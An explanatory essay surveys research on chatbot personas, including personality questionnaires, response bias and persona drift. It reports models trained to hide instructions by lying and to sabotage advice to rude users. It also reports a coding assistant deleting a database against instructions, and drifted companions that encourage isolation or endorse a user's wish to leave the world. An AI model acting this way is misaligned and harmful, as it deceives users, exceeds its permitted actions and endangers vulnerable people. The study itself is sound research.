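One candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation. As a model writes, it stores numbers for each piece of text it has processed and uses them to choose the next piece. These numbers can encode plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it had represented the word "rabbit" internally before starting the line. If another model took over halfway, it would receive the words so far but would have to form its own plan, and might end the line with "habit". On this view, the saver meets a new adviser whenever she opens a new chat, and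 may even meet one partway through a chat if the service passes a hard question to a different model. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to treat the whole thread as one individual, which would survive a switch of model but not the start of a new chat.

Another candidate is the persona as it exists in the model, meaning the mechanisms that produce a given character wherever it appears. On this view, the saver would meet the same adviser on Tuesday, and so would everyone else using that model. Beckmann and Butlin describe a user who grows attached to a character, loses the account, and then gets the same model to produce the same character again. The user seems to have partly recovered the character, although it remembers nothing of their time together. This view requires characters to occupy distinct regions in the network, because otherwise there would be no clear fact about whether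 the same one had returned. So far, the evidence for such regions is partial.

A third view combines the two: a conversation contains a new individual if its character changes, as can happen when a model drifts from the Assistant character over a long exchange. A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows how far a character can depend on its conversation. They took a chat in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious, and changed the numbers stored for its earlier replies but not the text. They then asked each version ten times who it was. The unaltered version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered version always called itself a language model. The model as a whole is a poor candidate for having a character, because it can play characters with incompatible values.

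Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between the conversation and the two kinds of persona, and the saver may not have to either. A test on 200 invented savers uses 200 separate conversations, so a tendency that appears across them, such as caution, must come from something that outlasts each one. She can reasonably expect the same caution on Tuesday if the company has kept the same model and instructions. What the chatbot learned about her debts on Monday stays in that conversation unless the product saved a note. Loyalty to her in particular would require both a lasting character and a lasting record of who she is, so it is much riskier to count on than caution.

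### What a user of a "neutral tool" would not look for

If the persona selection model is right, post-training always leaves an assistant with some character. Even a plain, businesslike assistant then has a character with its own tendencies, and a user who thinks of it as a calculator has no reason to look for them.

Marks and colleagues give an example of how a developer could create such a leaning by accident. Suppose an operator wants its chatbot to keep its instructions secret. The developer can train it to answer that it doesn't know of any instructions, or that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is false, and the theory predicts that rewarding it will make the character more willing to lie about other things. An insurer's chatbot trained to give the first reply could have this leaning even if it sounded neutral.

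*Story Imprinting* shows that a model can have a harmful tendency that doesn't appear when users are polite. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful person gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The researchers then had another model pose as a user seeking advice in 12 scenarios on subjects such as medicine, finance and home safety. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when this user turned rude, and in none when the user stayed polite. A model trained on the same number of stories without any sabotage gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

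A tester who was always polite would have found nothing wrong with this system. The researchers planted the leaning, so the experiment doesn't show how common such leanings are in real products. But thinking of the system as having a character could prompt a tester to check how it reacts to an insult, as people wonder about a new colleague.

Another of their experiments instilled a preference by training Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which a helper gives good advice on spreadsheets while the narration hints that the helper dislikes the work. When offered a choice between a spreadsheet task and giving emotional support, the trained model chose the spreadsheet task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after training on neutral stories. Someone who checked only the helpers' advice would have found nothing wrong with the training data.

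Critics of trait words could report all of these results without using such words. But the idea of a character gives people a reason to try rudeness, or to check whether a system that flatters poets also flatters people with business plans. It can also mislead people. Marks and colleagues expect human-like intentions from the Assistant but not human-like competence, since the network may fail to carry out what the character would intend. Models with advanced mathematical ability have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 before correcting itself. Few people who can discuss pensions fluently would make either mistake, so a user who pictures a careful person may not expect one.

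### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, a view often illustrated in the field with the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. One of their experiments counts against the purest form of the second view, because the Assistant's preferences affected what the network wrote as the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message about a coin toss that would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude completed the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the network before post-training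 typically gave the two results about equal chances.

Suppose a company trains a model to keep people talking. The network might learn to switch characters whenever a user loses interest, until one keeps the user talking. Each character could be consistently kind, and none need have the goal of holding the user's attention, yet the system as a whole would act to hold it. This should concern users of companions, because they could read a companion's character correctly and still be wrong about what the system does.

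The theory may also fit future systems less well. With more post-training, a model can learn more that did not come from any character in its pre-training text. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their theory predicted less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could in future. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is already an incomplete account of how AI behaves and a risky basis for making superintelligent AI safe.

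Anthropic also has an interest here, because it sells Claude and works hard on Claude's character. Its short account presents human-like behaviour more as the default result of training than as a design choice, and critics worried about corporate responsibility may think that is convenient for the company. However, the theory also makes a developer answerable for side effects it never directly trained for, and the main example is Claude behaving badly. Some of the other evidence concerns competitors' models.

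A more general objection is that most of the evidence came before the theory was written down. In a forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader argued that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so the theory would have seemed to fit even if the model trained on such code had stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the code in the experiment looked malicious, which the reader disputed. The co-author's stronger reply was that people who use archaic bird names are more likely to be from the 19th century, and nobody could have made the opposite result look like a success for the theory.

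The objection is stronger against everyday uses of trait words. A user who explains each surprising answer by picking a trait to fit it has predicted nothing. Calling a chatbot careful becomes a prediction when the user says in advance what it will recommend, preferably on a subject nobody has tested, such as the mortgage.

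## Do personality questionnaires predict what a model does?

A personality questionnaire would be the easiest way to predict what a chatbot will do. It is quicker than a trial on 200 invented savers, and it gives results in familiar words. If models that scored high on conscientiousness also did careful work, companies could publish a short profile with each model, and people could use it to choose an adviser. Some researchers think that questionnaires can measure models in this way, but others have compared models' answers with their behaviour and found little connection.

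### The claim that questionnaires work

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough case for questionnaires. They tested 18 models with two Big Five questionnaires, one of 300 statements and one of 44. A model that takes a questionnaire once yields only one score per trait, which is too little for statistics, so they had each model answer as 1,250 simulated respondents. Each respondent was a different combination of one of 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes"), one of five ways of introducing each statement and one of five ways of presenting the answer scale.

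They then ran the checks that psychologists run on a new questionnaire for people. Statements about the same trait should get consistent answers. Two questionnaires for the same trait should agree with each other, and more closely than either does with questionnaires for other traits. Scores should also show the same associations as they do in people, so that agreeable respondents report less aggression, for example. Large post-trained models did well. In GPT-4o, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Models that had only been pre-trained failed, with correlations close to 0.

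The researchers could also raise or lower a trait by putting adjectives such as "very talkative" in the prompt. In 11 of 12 models, the average correlation between the level they asked for and the resulting score was 0.80 or more. The most capable models wrote different social media posts when the prompt gave them a different personality.

None of this shows that the scores predict behavior. The 11 outside measures that Serapio-García and colleagues used, such as aggression and creativity, were also questionnaires. When a model rates itself as cooperative and also denies getting into fights, this shows that it can produce answers that go together. The social media posts are better evidence, but they show a change in how a model writes, which is closer to style than to what it would recommend. And the 1,250 respondents were characters that the prompts described. The results show that a good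 model can stick to a description, but they are much weaker evidence of how it behaves without one.

*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, limits the claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to find out how well a given test predicts real-world behaviour.

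### Comparing answers with actions

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, made that comparison for 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. It also did tasks that the researchers had adapted from psychology experiments:

- **Risk.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
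- **Bias.** The model matches words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups, and the researchers measure how lopsided the matches are.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions, half of them about things that don't exist, and states how confident it is. It then reviews each answer and states its confidence again. The researchers check whether its confidence fits its accuracy and whether the two ratings agree.
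- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposite opinion. The researchers record whether it switches.

The expected pattern came from earlier research on people, which found, for instance, that extraverts tend to take more risks and that people with strong self-regulation tend to stereotype less. Each model went through everything 27 times, with varying instructions and varying amounts of randomness in its word choice.

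About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, which is more than chance would usually produce. But only 52% of these significant links ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. So even where a model's answers and actions were connected, its score did not reliably indicate which way it would act. The largest models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, 64% ran in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen3's result was clearly above chance.

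The researchers then told the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose enough to identify which runs had used this persona. In a typical comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds that a run had used the persona by about 50. The same rise in sycophancy, which tends to accompany agreeableness in people, multiplied the odds by about 1.03. Telling models to be self-disciplined similarly raised their self-regulation scores without reliably changing how many cards they turned over. An operator who writes "you are a prudent, disciplined adviser" into a chatbot's instructions may therefore change little beyond how the chatbot describes itself.

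Personas can still affect what a model does. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) report in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* that personality prompts change models' scores on tests of ability and safety. But a prompt can change behaviour without producing the change its trait words suggest.

Han and colleagues looked for links within each model, across its repeated runs. They would therefore have found no link in a model that always called itself careful and always played carefully, because neither its answers nor its play would vary. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, avoided this problem by comparing score levels. They wrote short situations that call for a decision and kept the 11 in which people's choices correlated with their questionnaire scores, though loosely (0.21 to 0.54, in groups of 47 or 94 people). Fourteen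 models then answered a questionnaire and responded to the same situations, giving each decision as a number from 0 to 99 with a short explanation. Another model, GPT-5.4, turned each decision into a trait score from 1 to 5, which the researchers adjusted to fit the spread of scores among people.

The gap is the average squared difference between self-reported scores and scores based on decisions. For people it was 0.445. GPT-4o had a smaller gap, at 0.283, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a slightly larger one, at 0.505. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 1.834. In the Qwen3 family the gap widened with model size, from 0.189 in the smallest model to 1.541 in the largest, but the smallest model's gap was low only because its scores stayed near the middle of the scale on everything. The gaps were widest for neuroticism. GLM-5's self-reported score was 1.08, or almost perfectly calm, while the score based on its decisions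 was 3.39.

These behaviour scores depend partly on how GPT-5.4 interprets the explanations, so a model that writes at length about what could go wrong might score as anxious whatever number it chose. Still, Yang and colleagues used newer models, different tasks and a different measure from Han and colleagues, and they also found that many models' self-descriptions predict their decisions poorly.

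### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

If a chatbot rates both "I avoid unnecessary risks" and "I enjoy taking chances" at 4 out of 5, the two answers can't both indicate caution. A simpler explanation is that it tends to pick 4. Psychologists call this a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question says. They guard against it by mixing forward items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with reversed items, where agreement indicates less.

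Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate bias from trait. They describe each answer as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the answer that respondent $i$ (a person or a model) gives to item $j$, and $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The respondent's true level of the trait is $\theta_i$. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. The respondent's bias $b_i$ is positive for a tendency to choose high numbers and negative for a tendency to choose low ones. The remaining term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is random noise.

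The trait pushes answers to forward and reversed items in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way. Over many items the noise roughly averages out. If $F$ is a respondent's average answer to the forward items and $R$ the average answer to the reversed ones, then

$$\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward items about caution and 3.6 on reversed ones. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3, barely above the midpoint, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9. A person who averages 4.2 and 1.8 has a trait score of 4.2 and no bias.

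| | Forward average | Reversed average | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Person | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |

A questionnaire with only forward items gives both the person and the model 4.2, so they look equally cautious. With only reversed items, and scores flipped so that a high score still means caution, the person still gets 4.2 but the model gets 2.4 and looks slightly reckless. A questionnaire with equal numbers of each gives the model 3.3, because the bias cancels out. Many widely used questionnaires have few or no reversed items.

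Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 post-trained models (46 open and 10 proprietary), treating each model as one respondent with no persona. They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from the 300-item Big Five questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, some through questions and others through choices between gambles. For comparison, they had answers from 20,993 people to the Big Five items and from 1,507 people to the risk instruments.

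If traits explain how respondents differ, those with high averages on forward items should have low averages on reversed ones, which gives a negative correlation. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. The researchers convert such a correlation $\rho$ into the share of the differences that comes from bias:

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

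where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ measure how much respondents vary in bias and in trait. For neuroticism that gives 84% for models and 9% for people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed positive when the researchers left them out.

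Response bias also makes poor questionnaires look reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, rises when answers to different items correlate, and a habit of choosing high numbers makes them correlate strongly. On instruments with almost no reversed items, the models' alphas ran from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally read as good evidence of a trait. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to nearly zero. Across all 29 instruments, the proportion of reversed items correlated with consistency at −0.95 for models, against −0.41 for people.

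The same thing happened with gambles. A model may choose option B because B is risky, or because the model tends to choose B. Researchers can tell these apart only if the risky option is sometimes A. Behavioural tests therefore need the same care as questionnaires. If a tester always listed cash first, a financial chatbot that recommended cash 180 times out of 200 might only be favouring the first option.

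Meyer and colleagues checked several other explanations for the bias. Neither showing the models the items one at a time instead of all together nor reversing the answer scale made much difference. The bias does not look like ordinary flattery or agreeableness, because some models tend to agree and others to disagree. Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes it.

Better models have less of this bias. On the instruments with enough items of both kinds, it averaged 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. There were only ten proprietary models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, and they dated from spring 2026. Models released since may be less biased still, so the figure of 81–90% may not hold for them.

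These results don't necessarily contradict those of Serapio-García and colleagues, who compared characters played by one model, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared models that had no character to play. A model could answer consistently when playing a timid librarian or a daredevil, and still differ from other models mainly in how it uses the rating scale when it answers without a character.

### Asking about one particular act

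Another reason the Big Five might fail to predict what a model does is that they predict single acts badly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Someone's general agreeableness is a poor guide to whether they will give way in a particular argument. Asking what they intend to do in that argument works much better. This is the idea behind the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which intentions depend on people's attitude to an act, what they think others expect and how much control they feel they have. Stated intentions correlate with later behaviour at about 0.47.

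Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried this on 11 models, using the same four kinds of task as *The Personality Illusion*, which several of them had worked on. A Big Five item might read "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the new items were more like "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The task came either in the same conversation as the questions or in a new one, where the model had no record of its answers. The researchers never told the models to be consistent.

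When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, models' answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of 0.40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk. On the same tasks, the best Big Five traits had correlations of 0.06 or 0.07, which are indistinguishable from zero. When the questions and tasks were in separate conversations, the results depended on the behaviour. In the table, the honesty row uses questions about attitude and the other rows use questions about intention. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour matched across the two kinds of run.

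| Behaviour | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two kinds of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the sycophancy tests, each questionnaire covered one of two opposite policies, such as relying on one's own judgement or deferring when unsure, and the models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just been asked about. Their answers were similar whether or not the questionnaire was in the same conversation as the task, but their behaviour changed when the two were separated. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation between behaviour in the two settings was −0.96, so the runs in which it deferred most after the questionnaire were those in which it deferred least without it. The questions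 had worked as a mild instruction, so a safety test that puts them in the same conversation as the task could pass a model that flatters its users in ordinary use.

The implicit bias result has a different explanation. Models made almost the same associations whatever came before, which suggests that training had fixed them. But the more firmly a model stated its intention to categorise people without bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Its answers therefore carry information, but anyone who took them at face value would predict the opposite of what it did.

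Self-reports predict behavior best for honesty, but Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because the two policies in the honesty questionnaire were not true opposites. When the researchers pooled the tasks, most models' self-reports also failed to predict their behavior. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between the two across separate conversations. Giving models one of 30 detailed personas made their answers steadier in three-quarters of the cases, but it did not restore the link in any of the other nine models.

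So the Big Five were only part of the problem in the earlier study. A developer who wants to know whether a model will overstate its confidence may learn something by asking it about exactly that. The developer would still have to check the answer against the model's behaviour in a fresh conversation, and would learn nothing about flattery from a check on honesty.

### Consistent self-portraits

Two studies from autumn 2026 report that models describe themselves consistently. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian, and repeated them with different amounts of randomness. Answers about personality were very stable, while those about symptoms of anxiety and depression varied more, as they do in people. The researchers conclude that models have "coherent and relatively stable"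 profiles, but by "profile" they mean only a pattern of answers, which they did not check against behaviour.

Stability is weak evidence of a trait, because Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is stable too. A model that always leans towards high numbers will produce much the same profile every time. But bias alone doesn't explain all of Fedorinina and colleagues' results. The BFI-2, one of the questionnaires they used, has as many reversed items as forward ones. Meyer and colleagues' findings suggest that its scales should have alphas near zero, but they reached 0.75 to 0.89, possibly because the models were given each questionnaire whole and could make later answers fit earlier ones. When the models were asked to explain their choices, some of the explanations referred to avoiding contradictions. Meyer and colleagues did test that way of presenting items, but only on open models,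 so the best commercial models might answer more consistently when given all the questions at once.

A model can answer consistently and still describe itself too favourably. One questionnaire includes a "lie scale" to detect people who present themselves as implausibly good, for example by denying common small faults. Eighteen of the 22 models had raised scores on it. Fedorinina and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards safe and considerate replies. The same training could explain why GLM-5 and others describe themselves as much calmer than their decisions suggest.

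The study also compared 15 people with the chatbots they regularly used. Across 40 scales, the correlation between each person's profile and their chatbot's ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. Two strangers' profiles would probably correlate too, because most people score high on certain scales and low on certain others, so the match alone doesn't show that chatbots take on their users' personalities. Comparing each user with other people's chatbots would show how much of the match is specific to that user and their own chatbot.

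In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as kind and cruel, with a separate prompt for each pair. They compared the results with the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. For most commercial models, the traits went together much as they do in fiction, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87. GPT-5's ratings were closest to those of characters such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and Janet, the all-knowing assistant in *The Good Place*. Most of the open models described themselves inconsistently, as when Llama 4 rated itself both kind and traitorous.

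Since the models saw one pair at a time, they could not have arranged their answers to fit together. Something in the commercial models holds a coherent picture of an assistant, as the persona selection model would predict. That picture may still be inaccurate. Prama and colleagues compared it with reports of real failures. Models rated themselves knowledgeable, but lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot invented. The models mostly rated themselves careful and well behaved, but in April 2026 a coding assistant running on Claude deleted a company's main database in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands without being asked.

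These incidents came from news reports and lawsuits, and the researchers did not test the 22 models for the same failures. A model that obeys nearly all its instructions may accurately describe itself as obedient and still do great damage once. The incidents show that a good self-description doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but they can't show how often such descriptions are wrong. Han and colleagues' tasks are less dramatic but better suited to that question, because the same models completed both the questionnaire and the tasks.

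### What a published score allows people to conclude

Suppose a company advertises that its financial chatbot scores 4.2 out of 5 for caution. Taken alone, the score means that the model described itself as cautious when asked particular questions in a particular way. It may also predict how the chatbot will describe itself if a customer asks, but it does not support the conclusion that the chatbot will be careful with the customer's savings.

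Before drawing that conclusion from the score, the customer would need to know whether the questionnaire had enough reversed items, because without them a score that should be 3.3 could come out as 4.2. The customer would also need to know whether the company tested the model with the same instructions that the chatbot uses. Most importantly, someone would have to have shown that the score predicts financial recommendations made in a separate conversation. A company that had done all this would have a record of the recommendations and could publish it instead of the score.

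Scores may still help in choosing between models. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences in models' answers about specific acts correlate with differences in what the models do. A buyer with 20 candidates could use such questions to decide which few to test properly. Meyer and colleagues studied general traits and attitudes to risk, so this finding doesn't contradict theirs. But it suggests that their pessimism about borrowed questionnaires should not extend to every question put to a model.

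The figure of 81–90% also doesn't show that models have no traits, because it is a share of the differences *between* models. Suppose all 56 models recommended cash to nine savers in ten, and said so accurately when asked. They would not differ in caution, so $\sigma_\theta^2$ would be zero, and the formula would attribute 100% of the remaining differences to bias. Yet every model would have a strong and important leaning. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models lack dispositions, and mention helpfulness and sycophancy as tendencies that post-training may have produced.

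On the Big Five, their models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, so those answers give little sign of a strong leaning that all the models share. Other results do suggest shared leanings. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, 13 of the 14 models described themselves as less neurotic than their decisions implied, and raised lie scores were nearly as common among the 22 models that Fedorinina and colleagues tested. Both teams could see this because they compared models with an outside standard, such as how people answer or what the model goes on to do. Google's study of advice scenarios and research on models' risk preferences test for shared leanings in what models recommend.

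Such leanings are also the hardest for a user to notice. Someone who suspects one chatbot of being too cautious might put the same question to two others. If all three lean the same way, their agreement will seem to confirm the first chatbot's answer.

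## Does an AI's character last through long conversations and model updates?

A test of what a chatbot recommends shows how it behaved on the day of the test, usually in short conversations. But a saver who found a chatbot careful in March may still be following its suggestions in May, and someone with a companion may talk to it for hours every evening. The chatbot's character can change in that time, either because the conversation itself moves the model away from its usual persona, which researchers call persona drift, or because the company changes the model.

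### Finding the usual persona inside a network

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the usual persona in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open-weight models that anyone can download and inspect. In this study, the one Beckmann and Butlin describe, each model played 275 roles. For each role, the researchers asked 240 questions under each of five instructions, which gave 1,200 replies. One question asked how the character views people who take credit for others' work. The researchers discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role.

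While a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Lu and colleagues recorded these numbers at a middle layer and averaged them over each role's replies. They also averaged the numbers from replies in which the model answered as itself. Then they found the direction along which the roles' averages differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the model's default persona lay very close to the consultants' end.

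The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of that direction:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{default}}$ is the model's average activity when it answers as itself, and $\bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over all the roles. A reply's position on the axis is how far the model's activity during that reply lies along the direction $v$. A high position means the model is working much as it does in its default persona, while a low one means it is working as it does when it plays someone else, though the role can't be identified from the position alone.

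To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed models along it. When told it was a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. After a push away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often made the models' prose mystical and theatrical. The axis also affected models that had only been pre-trained, favouring helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants, as the persona selection model would predict.

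### Conversations that cause drift

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models pose as users and hold 100 conversations of up to 15 exchanges on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end when the simulated user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or asking about the model's own nature. This happened in all three models, whichever of three AI systems played the user.

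Replies tended to fall low on the axis after messages such as a user's account of hands shaking too badly to do pottery, or a complaint that the model was "still hedging". They tended to fall high after requests for checklists, explanations and edits. The content of the latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, rather than simply on the length of the conversation, and practical questions can bring it back. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker who dealt in inside information and readily gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it returned to its default range and then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

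Drift matters more if it changes what a model will do. To measure this, the researchers had the models play roles at many distances from the Assistant, then followed the opening exchange with a harmful request, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further a model was from the Assistant end, the more often it complied, and harmful replies were very rare near that end. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation in harmful replies. Much of the rest depends on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

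This experiment used roles that the researchers had assigned and included questions about ransomware, which few lonely people would ask a companion. Three case studies come closer to ordinary use. In one, a simulated user who was afraid to tell anyone about a trauma gradually withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised to "be with you forever" without encouraging them to see anybody else. In another, Llama claimed a special bond with a distressed user and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, instead of recognising an emergency. In the third, Qwen encouraged a user who thought they were awakening its consciousness, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. In all three, the model's position fell as its replies got worse. Each case is a single conversation that the researchers set up to look for failures, so the cases show that such failures can happen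 but not how often.

### Holding a model in place

If drift causes some of the harm, preventing it should reduce the harm. Lu and colleagues tried this with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis and corrects the network's activity whenever it falls below that:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the activity at one layer, $v$ is the axis (scaled to length 1), $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the current position and $\tau$ is the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2 units in the direction of the Assistant and the position becomes 5. The researchers set the minimum near the model's typical position when it answers as itself, and applied it at 8 of Qwen's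 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a villainous role to get harmful answers. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% (Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives "roughly 50%" in its summary for general readers). The models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of around 30%.

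When the researchers replayed the case studies with capping, the models still offered emotional support but also suggested contact with other people. Qwen also kept playing the broker, but turned the conversation towards legal alternatives. This is useful for companion apps, whose customers want a character rather than a consultant, because a developer may be able to let a model play a friend and still keep some of the Assistant's judgement. However, nobody has shown that users would find such a companion as engaging, and the company would have to accept any loss of engagement.

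### Why companions are more exposed

Questions like the saver's, about interest rates, keep a model in its default persona, the Assistant. People who use a chatbot for company are much more likely to tell it about their distress or ask whether it really feels anything, and these subjects moved all three models away from that persona. A companion app may also start further from the Assistant, because the operator has already told the model to play another character.

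Real conversations show a similar pattern, at least among people who reported harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21% of its messages. Such messages, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues note that these topics may prolong conversations or may come up because a conversation is already long. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so the 21% figure does not describe companion users in general.

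### Drift in commercial models

Lu and colleagues needed access to the models' internal activity, so they could not test the leading commercial systems. Other researchers have looked for drift in what such systems write. The most extensive test concerns coding, where Lu and colleagues saw little drift. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took a programmer's session of 9,643 steps with a coding assistant, gave 23 models the session up to each of 12 points, and then asked them an unrelated question. Asked for its favourite programming language, a model might say it had no preferences after meaningless filler text of the same length, but choose Python after the real session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the style of an assistant. For 17 of the 23 models, the average score was at least 0.3 lower after the real session than after the filler.

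The contrast with Lu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They measured internal activity while a model answered questions about code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions. A preference for Python is also harmless. But the shift in style came with some change in conduct. After the real session, Claude models more often ignored an instruction to reply with only a single command. Across a larger set of 57 sessions, the shift was present by the first tenth of a session and did not grow, which again suggests that a conversation's content matters more than its length. The size of the effect is uncertain because the AI judges disagreed, and some saw no drift on average. In a September 2026 extension with newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted.

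Characters that users choose can fade too. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models instructed to be cold became warmer and more humanlike as the conversation went on, and that models instructed to be sarcastic became milder. In *Stable Personas* (2026), seven models kept describing themselves in line with their assigned persona, while visible signs of it declined. A user who suspected that a companion had changed would therefore learn little by asking it.

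None of this involves a vulnerable user. In the nearest test on a commercial product, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) had an AI system pose as a user with delusional, manic or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants copied its messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website for 20 exchanges in each of 14 scenarios. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth exchange and less often after that, as the conversation became more worrying. ChatGPT-5 suggested it more often towards the end. The two models suggested help at similar rates overall, so the totals alone would not have shown this difference.

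Drift in manner is well established in some commercial models of 2026, though not in all. There is good evidence for the more dangerous kind, in which a distressed user's messages lead a model to encourage isolation, only in the open models that Lu and colleagues studied. The decline in ChatGPT-4o's referrals is a milder version of it, but OpenAI has since withdrawn that product.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter people

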